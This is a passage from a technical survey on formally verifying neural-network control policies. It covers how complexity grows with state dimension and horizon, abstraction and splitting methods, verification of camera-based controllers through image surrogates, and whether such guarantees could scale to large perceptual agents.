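| 1.05 | 11 | 130 times | 17,000 times |
| 1.1 | 117 | 14,000 times | 190 million times |
| 1.2 | 9,100 | 83 million times | 7 × 10¹⁵ times |

Covering only the border also reduces these factors. With L = 1.1, the increase is a factor of 117 for two variables and 1.6 million for four.

The table covers only errors that exist at the start. If the verifier also adds an error of up to ε at each step, for example by rounding sets outwards to whole cells, the total after T steps can reach

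ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵀ − 1)/(L − 1).

With L = 1.1 and T = 50, that is 1,164ε. Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu (2021), in *Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar formula for the total reward from a state. If the reward at each step changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, the total reward over the horizon changes by at most

L_r(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ)

per unit. For 50 steps, this is about 1,281 L_r with L = 1.1, 51 L_r with L = 1, and only 10 L_r with L = 0.9. A policy that brings nearby runs together therefore makes long horizons much easier to verify. The formula doesn't apply directly to a failure probability, because failure switches abruptly from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe region. It does apply to a smoother measure of danger, such as the distance to an obstacle.

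Using one value of L for the whole system is pessimistic, because runs may separate quickly in one direction and not at all in the others. If errors grow by 10% per step in a single direction, the verifier needs narrower cells only in that direction, so 50 steps require 117 times as many cells, regardless of the number of variables. However, the verifier's sets can grow even if the runs stay equally far apart, as the boxes around the rotating square did. L then has to describe the growth of the sets.

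If error doesn't grow, a longer horizon adds fairly little computation. The number of set computations needed to follow separate pieces is the number of pieces times the number of steps, so Rober and How's 648 boxes and 52 steps required 33,696.

### A lower bound that applies to every splitting rule

A better splitting rule cannot always avoid the exponential growth. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, prove this for a standard problem in optimal control. The state has n variables, the action has m variables, and each step has a cost. The total multiplies the cost at step t by αᵗ, where α is below 1, so later costs count for less. The next state is random, and the cost and the probability density of the next state change smoothly. The task is to compute the lowest expected total cost from every state to within ε.

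An algorithm can learn about the system only by asking for the cost or the density at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of questions it needs is at least proportional to

(1 / ((1 − α)²ε))²ⁿ⁺ᵐ.

If the influence of the system's starting state also fades at a steady rate, (1 − α)² becomes 1 − α. With a single fixed policy there is no action to choose, so m disappears and the exponent is 2n. The factor of 2 arises because the density depends on both the current state and the next one. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of questions by 16 for two state variables and by about 17 million for twelve.

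Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988), in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*, give a simple proof for one state variable and a fixed policy:

1. Draw a square with the current state on one axis and the next state on the other, and cut it into cells of side δ. At first, all next states are equally likely, and higher states cost more.
2. Suppose the algorithm asks about too few cells. In the cells it skipped, change the density by at most δ/2, so that low-cost states become slightly more likely and high-cost states slightly less likely.
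3. The algorithm gets the same answers as before, so it returns the same result. But the true expected cost has fallen by an amount proportional to δ/(1 − α).
4. To keep the error below ε, the algorithm has to look at cells with a side of about (1 − α)ε, and there are about (1/((1 − α)ε))² of those.

The algorithm may choose each question based on earlier answers, so the bound also covers adaptive refinement. Chow and Tsitsiklis conclude that, for this problem, "adaptation does not help". The bound also holds when the user cares about only one start state, because the hidden change lowers the cost from every state. If a threshold lies between the old and new costs, the algorithm cannot determine which side the true cost is on.

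This is strong evidence against a universal splitting rule, but it doesn't show that any particular policy is hard to verify. The proof treats the system as a black box, whereas most of the verifiers described so far use the equations of motion and the network's weights. One bound computed over a cell can rule out hidden changes that would otherwise take many queries to find. The theorem's lower bound is also for the worst system in a very broad class. Chow and Tsitsiklis expect a lower exponent for systems whose higher derivatives are bounded too. The theorem doesn't apply to deterministic environments, because their next state has no density.

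The noise also explains why the horizon has a milder effect here. The bound grows as a power of 1/(1 − α), which is roughly the number of steps that matter, rather than exponentially as Lᵀ does. The density changes smoothly, so two nearby states lead to almost the same distribution of next states, and small differences don't multiply from step to step.

Chow and Tsitsiklis (2007), in *Errata "The Complexity of Dynamic Programming"*, corrected one remark in their 1989 paper, that finding a nearly optimal policy must be as hard as computing the costs. They still think this is probably true, but their short argument doesn't prove it. The correction doesn't affect verification, where the policy is already given.

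*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another lower bound, under which the number of simulator calls needed for planning can double with every step of the horizon. That bound is for choosing actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a policy that is already fixed. Randomised algorithms can sometimes avoid the curse of dimensionality, though *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how widely these algorithms apply.

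### Why the network can be hard to analyse

The bounds above count questions about the system and exclude the difficulty of analysing the policy network. Deciding whether a network has any unsafe input is NP-complete, as *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. A computer can quickly check a proposed unsafe input, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. Checking a single decision is a special case of checking a closed loop, so closed-loop verification is at least as hard in the worst case.

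NP-completeness alone doesn't say whether the difficulty comes from the number of inputs or the number of neurons. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, separate the two. A network whose neurons output max(z, 0) divides its input space into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function. With d inputs and h hidden layers of w neurons, the number of regions is at most proportional to

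wʰᵈ.

A verifier can go through the regions one at a time. For two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the formula gives about 17 million regions with two inputs and 3 × 10¹⁴ with four, though trained networks may have far fewer.

Froese and colleagues prove that this simple method is close to the best possible in the worst case, given the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Even with one hidden layer, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d. For a policy that reads the state directly, d is the number of state variables, so the network can cause a curse of dimensionality independently of the environment. If the number of inputs and layers is small and fixed, however, the running time grows only as a power of the network's width.

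If the environment's equations are also piecewise linear, running the closed loop over a horizon of T steps is equivalent to evaluating one network with at least T times as many hidden layers, and the exponent in this worst-case count grows by the same factor.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that small random changes to the weights are not enough, in general, to make hard networks easy to verify exactly. He adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight of a network whose weights lie between −1 and 1. Under a standard assumption, no exact verifier can then have a short average running time for every original network, even if the networks have only one hidden layer. But his hard networks encode logic formulas, with one input for each logical variable. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem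 about policies with four or six inputs, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

Splitting neurons instead of states can still produce exponentially many cases in the worst case, since every unstable neuron can double the number. Marzari and colleagues also point out in their survey that branch and bound may need exponentially many calls to the verifier.

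Counting unsafe inputs is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is #P-complete, one of the hardest problems of counting solutions, and proposes a randomised method that estimates the count with a known limit on the error. The difficulty of counting matters mainly to a user who wants to know what share of the start states is unsafe. A verifier doesn't need an exact count to prove that no start state is unsafe, or that each has a failure probability below a threshold.

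### Zooming dimension

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of the dimension k. Some learning algorithms divide the space of states and actions into cells and split only the promising ones. The number of cells they need depends on the zooming dimension, which Sinclair and colleagues define in three steps:

1. The gap of an action in a state is the total reward lost by taking that action and then acting optimally, compared with acting optimally from the start.
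2. For each distance r, the near-optimal set Z_r contains the pairs of state and action whose gap is at most a constant times r.
3. The zooming dimension is the smallest d for which one can never fit more than c/rᵈ points into Z_r at a distance of at least r from each other, where c is a constant.

For example, with one state variable and one action variable, the whole space has two dimensions. If each state has a single best action and the reward falls steadily on both sides of it, the near-optimal state-action pairs lie in a thin strip along a curve, so the zooming dimension is 1. *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) uses an example with these dimensions and proves that its algorithm's total loss depends on the zooming dimension.

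The saving comes from the actions, because every state has a best action and the near-optimal set therefore always extends over the whole state space. Sinclair and colleagues prove that the zooming dimension is never below the number of state dimensions minus one. In experiments, they found that their algorithms concentrated on states that good policies visit, but they could not express this advantage in the theorem. *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (Kar and Singh, 2024) studies learning without a fixed end and gets an effective dimension of 2d_S + d_z + 3, where d_S is the number of state dimensions and d_z is the zooming dimension. A fixed grid gives 2(d_S + d_A) + 2, where d_A is the number of action dimensions. For a fixed policy, d_A is 0 and the adaptive formula is no better than the grid.

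The definition is more useful for verification if the set is changed to U_r, the reachable states whose failure probability is within a constant times r of the threshold. The exponent k then describes how fast the number of cells needed to cover U_r grows as r shrinks. Unlike the near-optimal set, U_r can be empty. If every reachable state is safe by a margin μ, refinement can stop at cells with a side proportional to μ, so the worst-case number of cells is proportional to (1/μ)ⁿ.

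### Factored abstractions

Other methods reduce the cost by using the structure of the system. Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, store the transition probabilities more compactly. With κ intervals per variable, there are κⁿ cells. An ordinary IMDP needs a lower and an upper bound for every action and every pair of cells, or

2κ²ⁿ × (number of actions)

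numbers. A factored IMDP has separate bounds for each variable's next interval. There are κ intervals for each of the n variables, so it needs only

2nκⁿ⁺¹ × (number of actions).

With four variables and 30 intervals each, the factored model has 6,750 times fewer transitions. The saving is smaller in practice because both models can leave out impossible transitions. For a robot moving in a plane, the factored model took 3.4 GB instead of 80 GB.

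The verifier multiplies the probabilities for the separate variables to get the probability of reaching a cell. This is valid only if the random disturbances to different variables are independent. A gust that both pushes a drone sideways and tilts it breaks this assumption, although a change of coordinates sometimes restores independence. Nazeri and colleagues learn the probabilities from samples, so they also need known limits on how quickly the system's behaviour changes between nearby states.

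The factored model gave better guarantees as well as using less memory. For a vehicle with three state variables and 1,000 samples per cell and action, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal while avoiding an obstacle rose from 0.0009 to 0.27. With 25,000 samples, it rose from 0.86 to 0.92. One reason is that the factored model counts a sample towards an interval if its possible next states fit inside that interval along one variable, while in the ordinary model they have to fit inside a whole cell along every variable.

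The planar robot has four state variables, 810,000 cells and nine actions. The ordinary method ran out of memory on a laptop with 18 GB. The factored method guaranteed a success probability of 0.87, but it took more than two hours and about 180 billion samples, or 25,000 for each cell and action. The number of cells is still κⁿ for n variables with κ intervals each. With 30 intervals per variable, six variables would need 729 million cells and twelve would need 5 × 10¹⁷.

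The controller designed in these experiments takes a single action throughout each cell. Verifying an existing neural policy would also require bounding how much the policy's actions vary within a cell.

### Splitting the system into parts

Compositional methods build a separate abstraction for each part of the system. If a system with 12 variables consists of six parts with two variables each, dividing each variable into ten intervals gives 6 × 100 = 600 cells instead of 10¹². The verifier then has to combine the results into a guarantee for the whole system.

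Verifying a system part by part is easy if the parts don't affect each other. Otherwise, the verifier can treat the influence of the other parts on each one as a disturbance of limited size. Nazeri and colleagues mention several conditions that make it valid to combine the parts this way, including small-gain conditions, which require the feedback between parts to be weak. For example, suppose an error in part A causes an error half as large in part B, and an error in B causes one 1.5 times as large in A. An error in A then returns to A at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times its original size, so the total error in A stays below four times the original. If the product were 1 or more, this argument would not limit the total.

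The planar robot's position and speed along one axis don't affect those along the other, so its equations split into two systems with 900 cells each. A requirement to stay within a rectangle splits in the same way, so a verifier could check it with 1,800 cells instead of 810,000. But this works only if the policy controls each axis using only that axis's position and speed. A neural policy usually takes all four variables as input, so a change in the north-south speed can alter the east-west acceleration.

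Compositional methods are therefore more promising for systems with a separate policy for each vehicle or room than for systems with a single large network. The factored approach can save even more memory if each variable depends on only a few others, an option Nazeri and colleagues leave for future work. But much of that advantage is also lost if the policy takes every variable as input.

### Symmetry and uneven cuts

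If moving or rotating the whole scene makes no difference, the verifier can leave out the variables that describe the scene's position and orientation. For two aircraft flying level, the full state has eight variables: two coordinates, a heading and a speed for each. If only relative position and heading matter, along with the two speeds, five variables are enough, and ten intervals per variable give 100,000 cells instead of 100 million. The environment, the policy and the unsafe region must all have this symmetry. A fixed obstacle or a steady wind may break it, and so may a network that reads absolute coordinates, even if its training environment was symmetric.

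Using symmetry between identical objects usually reduces the number of cells by less. If four vehicles are interchangeable, the verifier can treat their 24 orderings as one case. This divides the number of cells by at most 24 and doesn't reduce the number of variables in the exponent.

A verifier can also cut some variables more finely than others. Suppose the final error is at most

s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ,

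where wᵢ is the width of a cell along variable i and sᵢ measures how strongly that width affects the result. If two of 12 variables have s = 1, the other ten have s = 0.001, and the error may be at most 0.1, the verifier can leave the ten unimportant variables uncut. They contribute 0.01 to the error, which leaves 0.09 for the other two. A width of 0.045 for each is enough, so 23 × 23 = 529 cells suffice. Cubes would need 21 intervals along every variable, or about 7 × 10¹⁵ cells.

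This saving depends on the unimportant variables staying unimportant everywhere and for the whole horizon. If the policy switches from braking to coasting when one of them crosses some value, a small change in that variable can have a large effect. To handle this, CLIPPER re-estimates the sensitivities for each piece.

### The largest systems so far

These are some of the largest continuous systems with completed guarantees in the 2025 and 2026 experiments:

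| Method | System | State variables | Number of cells | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set-valued MDP | Heating for four rooms | 4 | 20,737 | Known equations and disturbance distribution |
| Factored IMDP | Planar robot | 4 | 810,000 | Independent noise, known limits on how quickly behaviour changes |
| CLIPPER | Attitude control | 6 | No fixed grid | Known equations, 30 discrete steps |
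| CORA | Quadrotor | 12 | No fixed grid | Known equations, limited range of start states |

The first two methods give probabilities, and the other two prove that a neural policy always meets its requirement. CORA's 33-second proof for the quadrotor would be impossible with a full grid of ten intervals per variable, but a reachable set doesn't need a grid. To describe a zonotope in 12 dimensions, the verifier stores its centre and a list of directions in which it extends. With 100 directions, that is 1,212 numbers, and each extra variable adds only 101.

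This advantage lasts as long as one set, or a few, is precise enough. If the verifier had to halve the quadrotor's start set along all 12 variables, it would have 4,096 sets to follow. At 33 seconds each, they would take about 38 hours on one processor. Halving along every variable again would give about 17 million sets and take more than 17 years.

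## How far has verification got with agents that act on camera images?

In the closed-loop examples so far, the policy reads the physical state directly. A policy that acts on camera images reads brightness values for every pixel instead, and these are too many for any verifier to split into cells. A grey image of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 values, and halving the range of each gives 2¹⁰²⁴ cells, or about 10³⁰⁸. A colour image of the same size has three values per pixel, which gives about 10⁹²⁵ cells.

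Even if a computer could list these cells, it would still need a way to tell which ones to check. Nearly all the cells contain only random speckle that no camera produces. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that picking out the others would require defining every image that looks like, say, a runway.

Verifiers of single decisions often start from one real image and let every pixel change slightly. This works poorly for a moving camera. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) explains that a slight change in the camera's angle can change every pixel, and that limits wide enough to cover those changes would be almost uninformative.

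### Splitting the state and generating the images

Researchers get round the problem by splitting the physical state, as before, and computing the images from it. They replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a function g that takes a state s and a few latent variables z and returns an image. The state determines where things appear in the image. The latent variables stand for whatever else can vary, such as the lighting. One step of the closed loop is then

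s′ = E(s, π(g(s, z))).

The surrogate and the policy together form a single network with inputs s and z, so the verifier can treat it like a policy that takes the state as input. Over a cell of states and all z in a given range, the verifier bounds the images, then the commands, then the next states.

In the emergency-braking task described below, the combined network has six inputs: the distance to an obstacle, the car's speed and four latent variables. The policy alone has 1,025 inputs, one for each pixel and one for the speed. The verifier splits only distance and speed, so dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells. Larger images make each cell slower to check but don't add cells.

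### From generative networks to world models

Katz and colleagues introduced this approach for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its wing. Their surrogate was a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces images from a state and some random numbers, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real images. After training, only the generator is needed.

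Katz and colleagues took the training images from a flight simulator and shrank them to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They divided the aircraft's sideways position and heading into a grid of 128 × 128 cells. With this surrogate, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that it gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds.

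*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced two sources of error in this method. The earlier method had bounded the steering command separately from the aircraft's motion, which loses the link between them, and rounded the reachable set outwards to whole cells after every step. Cai and colleagues put the equations of motion into the same calculation as the networks and analysed several steps at once. On the taxiing task, the set of cells where the aircraft could end up shrank from 661 to 240.

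They also introduced the emergency-braking benchmark, in which a car approaches a stationary vehicle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. A perception head, the part of the policy that processes the image, estimates the distance. A second network, trained by reinforcement learning, uses this estimate and the true speed to choose a brake command 20 times a second.

Rounding is a serious problem at this rate. A car at 3 m/s moves 0.15 m per step, while a cell is 0.6 m long. If the verifier rounds outwards after every step, the car may enter the next cell each time in the analysis, so even an almost stationary car 60 m away eventually hits the obstacle. Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they analysed one step at a time, but they proved 2,669 safe when they analysed three at a time. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463, leaving 3,868 (38.7%) undecided. With only 10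 commands a second, the undecided share fell to 7.4%, because the car moves further between roundings.

The latent variables of a GAN are another difficulty. They come from random noise, so nobody can say which range of values corresponds to real conditions, and a wider range loosens the bounds. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables. Its world model, a network that learns to predict what an agent will observe, produces exactly one image for each state. In four control tasks with 96 × 96 greyscale images, it matched the simulator's images better than a GAN did, and the reachable sets were between 2 and 637 times smaller. However, a model with one image per state cannot represent changes in lighting.

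Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) bring back latent variables in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, but give them a physical meaning. In their colour version of the braking task, the only latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The model first computes a set of image features h from the state, then adjusts them to the lighting:

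h′ = (1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z. A user can therefore say which conditions a proof covers. The model has only 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the GAN that Cai and colleagues used for colour images.

A geometric camera model can replace a learned generator. Estornell and colleagues divide a scene into parts, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and compute how each part moves in the image as the state changes. They combine the parts into upper and lower bounds on every pixel. These bounds are sound if the scene consists of such parts, which is realistic for simple scenes but not for a busy street.

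*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) handles more detailed scenes. It represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, which can be fitted to photographs, and computes bounds that cover every image a camera could see from a continuous range of positions and angles. The method works with more than 750,000 blobs. Here, too, the bounds are sound only for the reconstructed scene, which may differ from the real one.

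### Which state variable to split

Smaller cells help particularly when the agent acts on images. Geng and colleagues measured how much of the excess width of their reachable sets came from the surrogate and the policy, and how much came from the equations of motion. When the starting box was 1% as wide as the full range of start states, the surrogate and policy caused 36% to 62% of the excess on average, depending on the task. When the box was 10% as wide, they caused 83% to 96%.

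Geng and colleagues also ran a rare controlled comparison of splitting rules for the closed loop, using the same policies, verifier and time limits throughout. Their own rule, action-guided splitting, uses simulated runs to find the variable that makes the policy's actions diverge most, including at later steps. These are the percentages of the start set that remained undecided after 400 seconds for the tasks with two variables and 800 seconds for those with four:

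| Variable the verifier halves | Hill-climbing car (2 variables) | Pendulum (2) | Pole on a cart (4) | Braking (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | 20 | 22 | 81 |
| The widest | 1 | 13 | 18 | 76 |
| The one that most affects the predicted outcome | 1 | 4 | 63 | 61 |
| The one that most affects the current action | 1 | 8 | 86 | 83 |
| Chosen by action-guided splitting | 1 | 4 | 8 | 56 |

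The choice of how to split hardly mattered for the hill-climbing car, but it mattered a great deal for the cart, which has four variables. A single image doesn't show the cart's speed, for example, so a rule based on the current action never splits on it, even though the speed determines where the cart will be in later images. Action-guided splitting chose the speed in 34% of its splits.

This is good evidence for looking several steps ahead, but the comparison doesn't include the probability spread or the outcome gap. Even the best rule left more than half of the braking task undecided.

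### Emergency braking with grey images

Akinwande and colleagues returned to the original braking benchmark, with 20 commands a second, and used the same grey-image GAN as Cai and colleagues. Their procedure first looks for crashes by simulating thousands of random starts in each cell. It then tries to prove the remaining cells safe with a series of analyses:

1. Forward analysis bounds the reachable set step by step, for up to 238 steps.
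2. Abstraction optimization adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make them tighter, and adaptive refinement splits a cell into 4, 16 or 36 pieces.
3. Symbolic analysis computes several steps together, as Cai and colleagues did.
4. Backward analysis checks whether the last set from the forward analysis could still lead to a crash.

The procedure resolved all 10,000 cells. It proved 6,536 safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The table shows which analysis decided how many cells, and includes the colour version of the task:

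| Analysis | Grey images, GAN | Colour images, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (crash found) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Abstraction optimization and adaptive refinement | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |

The grey version took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about 43 days on one GPU. Nearly all of that went into the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open. The cells they had already proved safe took less than 10 GPU-hours. Cai and colleagues report 374 GPU-hours for their own method, but that figure is for 10 commands a second and a mixture of machines, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

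Optimization and refinement together decided only 551 cells, or 8% of those proved safe. This figure understates the value of splitting, because the procedure passes unproved pieces to the next analysis, so later analyses also work on split cells.

It also helps to know how many cells depend on the camera at all. In this benchmark, the car slows down by 2.53 m/s² even if the policy doesn't brake, and by 7.93 m/s² if it brakes fully. Without braking, a car at speed v stops within about

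v²/5.06 + 0.025v

metres, where the second term comes from the time steps. About 3,780 cells lie entirely beyond this distance, so they are safe whatever the policy sees. Another 3,300 or so contain states from which the car crashes even with full braking. The camera can therefore change the verdict in only about 2,900 cells.

Backward analysis decided 3,774 cells, nearly the same as the number that are safe without braking. This suggests that it mostly proved cells where the image makes no difference. If so, the other analyses proved about 2,760 cells where the image matters, and optimization and refinement account for a fifth of those. The earlier method of Cai and colleagues would also have proved nothing about the camera at 20 commands a second, because backward analysis decided all 2,669 cells that their method had proved safe.

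### Colour images and attention

With colour images, Akinwande and colleagues resolved 8,175 cells, or just over 80%, in 550 GPU-hours. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the other 1,825. They estimate that the whole task would take about 3,600 GPU-hours if the remaining cells are as hard as the last cells were with grey images.

The 80% figure overstates how close the task is to completion. The car moves the same way in both versions, so the camera again matters in only about 2,900 cells. If these include all the unresolved cells, as seems likely, the procedure has resolved about 1,100 of the 2,900, or 37%.

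Akinwande and colleagues also changed the task to make it easier to verify. The original colour benchmark uses a large GAN, and the resulting verification problem did not fit in their GPU's memory, so they used their world model instead. They also replaced the original perception head, which contains an attention layer, with a convolutional one. Cai and colleagues had kept both the GAN and the attention layer. They resolved 92% of the cells in about 3,600 GPU-hours, but only with 10 commands a second.

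To measure the effect of the perception head, Akinwande and colleagues tried three of them with the same world model and gave each about 10 GPU-hours:

| Perception head | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average error in distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 |
| Original size, with attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 0.166 |

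Attention more than halved the number of cells when heads were of similar size and accuracy. The largest head was the most accurate but by far the slowest to verify, so a developer who chooses a head for easy verification may get one that drives worse.

Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies variable quantities by each other. A convolution multiplies image values by fixed weights, and linear bounds pass through it without any error. An attention layer compares every position in the image with every other. For positions i and j, it computes a score

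qᵢ · kⱼ,

where qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of numbers that both depend on the image. The standard linear bounds on a product xy can be wrong by up to a quarter of the width of x times the width of y. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, this error is 1. At x = y = 0, for instance, the bounds are −1 and 1, although the product is exactly 0.

The layer then puts the scores through a softmax and multiplies the results by a third list of numbers that also depends on the image, and each operation adds error. With 16 × 16 positions there are 65,536 scores, each a sum of many products. Smaller cells help, since halving the widths of both x and y divides the error in their product by four, but the verifier then has to analyse the whole network again for each cell.

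The world model of Akinwande and colleagues also contains a product, γ(z) · h, but it occurs at only two points in the network and one factor depends only on the lighting. They avoided other operations that are hard to bound. For example, they used batch normalization, which multiplies by fixed numbers after training, instead of layer normalization, which divides by a number that depends on the image.

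### What the proofs cover

All these proofs are about the surrogate. As Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge, no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces. That camera was itself simulated, in the driving simulator CARLA, and only the height of the sun varied, so the proofs don't cover rain, dirt on the lens or an obstacle that looks different. Akinwande and colleagues also don't claim that their bounds account for every rounding error.

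The grey-image result covers even less variation. When Cai and colleagues trained the GAN, they drew each of its four latent variables from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For verification, they allowed only values between −0.01 and 0.01. Only about four in a billion random draws have all four values in that range, so the proof covers little more than one image for each distance.

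A crash in the surrogate may not happen with the real camera either, but it is easier to check because a tester can replay the run with the real camera. Akinwande and colleagues cite research on two-armed robots in which failures found in a world model also occurred in the real system.

### Measuring the difference from the camera

Katz and colleagues made the first attempt to measure how well a surrogate covers the real images. For each training image, they searched for the most similar image a generator could produce for the same state. The search showed that one of their generators was unsuitable, because it drew the runway only as it looks between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any image that shows a dash. But the test checks only images that someone has already collected.

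Akinwande and colleagues instead measured the average error on images kept out of training. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the error for the colour braking task was 0.118 with their world model and 0.191 with the GAN. This comparison is biased towards the world model, because it received the correct height of the sun for each image, while the GAN's latent variables were fixed at the centre of their range. For the taxiing task, the world model's error was 0.032. The surrogates are much less accurate for a street scene than for a runway, even with very small images.

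Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove what it would take to transfer a guarantee to the real camera, in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. Let h(s, ω) be the real image for state s in conditions ω. They assume that for every s and ω there is some z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

Every real image is within a distance ε of one that the surrogate can generate. The verifier checks the policy on all images within ε of a generated one. These include every real image, so the computed reachable set contains every real state, and a policy proved safe with the surrogate is also safe in reality.

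The theorem reduces the problem to proving the assumption, which nobody has done for a real camera. A finite set of images cannot establish it, because it concerns every state and every condition. With average errors as large as those in the braking task, ε would probably have to be large, so the verifier would have to allow for many images that no camera produces.

Ma and colleagues also use statistics to avoid splitting the start states. They draw start states at random and verify each one for all values of the latent variables. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate, from the share that passed, a lower bound on the share of all start states that are safe. If 1,000 out of 1,000 pass, for example, at least 94.8% of all start states are safe with 99% confidence. This bound also relies on the assumption about ε. They tested the method in two simulators and on a small physical car.

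Geng and colleagues compared whole runs instead of images in an earlier version of their paper. They ran the closed loop twice from each random start, once with the simulator's images and once with the world model's, and recorded the largest difference between the two runs at any step. They then used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound on the next one. With 199 pairs of runs, for instance, the 190th smallest difference is a bound that holds for a new pair with a probability of at least 95%.

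Widening the reachable sets by this bound made many proofs fail. The share of successful cells that the verifier could prove fell only from 96% to 94% for the hill-climbing car, but from 93% to 65% for the pendulum. It fell from 85% to 13% for the pole on a cart, because small errors grow quickly in that system. The 95% figure applies to starts drawn from the whole start set, so the errors could be concentrated in a few cells. The current version of the paper omits this step and leaves the transfer to the real system for future work.

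Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use no generated images in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. Their method is for systems in which one network estimates a few quantities, such as position, and a separate controller acts on the estimates. They measure the estimation error in sample runs, compute a bound on it and use this bound in an ordinary reachability analysis.

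The method divides the state space into regions with separate error bounds. A single bound would be too loose, since a camera's images may, for example, be blurred only at high speed. A search algorithm places the borders between regions so that the errors widen the reachable sets as little as possible. This is another form of adaptive partitioning. Each additional region can make the analysis branch, however, because a reachable set may overlap several regions. The method merges similar branches to limit the computation, which makes the sets somewhat larger.

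Error bounds that depend on the state gave much smaller reachable sets than bounds that depend on time, in tests on the hill-climbing car with a camera and on a small racing car that measures distances by laser. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability for new runs that resemble the recorded ones, so it doesn't apply in fog if all the recordings come from clear days.

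## Could refinement ever cover large agents that act on raw perception?

The camera experiments used small images, small networks and only a few state variables. A self-driving car or a household robot may run a far larger network on several video streams and remember what it saw minutes ago. Nobody has shown that refinement can't cover such an agent, since the complexity results concern worst cases. But refinement could succeed only if

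- a short list of numbers describes everything that matters for safety,
- those numbers determine which situations are unsafe,
- the verifier can bound what the agent does in each cell, including the effect of its memory, and
- people have good reason to trust the model of the environment.

There is also a public dispute about these conditions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Its examples include a driving agent and a household robot.

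### How many variables does a scene need?

The main argument in favour is that a large observation doesn't need a large state. In the emergency-braking task, the policy took more than a thousand pixels as input, but the verifier only had to split distance and speed. On a motorway with one vehicle ahead, the state for a driving agent might be just the gap and the two speeds, which gives a million cells if each is split into 100 intervals.

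City traffic is much harder. If every other road user needs four variables (two for position, one for heading and one for speed), ten of them need 40, and ten intervals per variable give 10⁴⁰ cells. At any given moment, most road users are too far away to matter, so a good method might need far fewer cells. But the number of road users is also unknown, because some may be hidden, such as a child standing behind a parked van.

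For the household robot, a cup needs six variables, three for position and three for orientation, so 30 such objects need 180. A towel has no short exact description. A simulator that represents it as a grid of 20 × 20 points tracks 1,200 coordinates.

A narrow safety requirement involves fewer variables, but the policy's behaviour may still depend on a great many. Suppose the robot's arm must never move faster than 0.25 m/s when a person is within a metre. The arm's speed and the distance to the nearest person are enough to determine whether the robot is breaking this rule, but not what it will do next, because the policy also reacts to the towel, the lighting and everything else in view. The verifier has to let all of these vary within each cell, so its bounds on the arm's speed may be too loose to prove that the robot obeys the rule.

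### What counts as unsafe?

A requirement such as "don't hit a pedestrian" is hard to write as a condition on pixels. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by defining safety on the physical state, which mostly works for driving because a collision means two shapes overlap. But good driving involves more than avoiding collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" of formal rules ranked by priority, so that a car may, for instance, cross a solid line to avoid a cyclist.

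Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the household robot tidy, fetch things and move around people, "ensuring no harm comes to humans". A verifier could check limits on force and speed, but a robot that stays within both can still bring someone the wrong medicine. They acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed edge cases. They also warn that if a capable system optimises for a simple substitute for harm, the substitute may stop tracking real harm.

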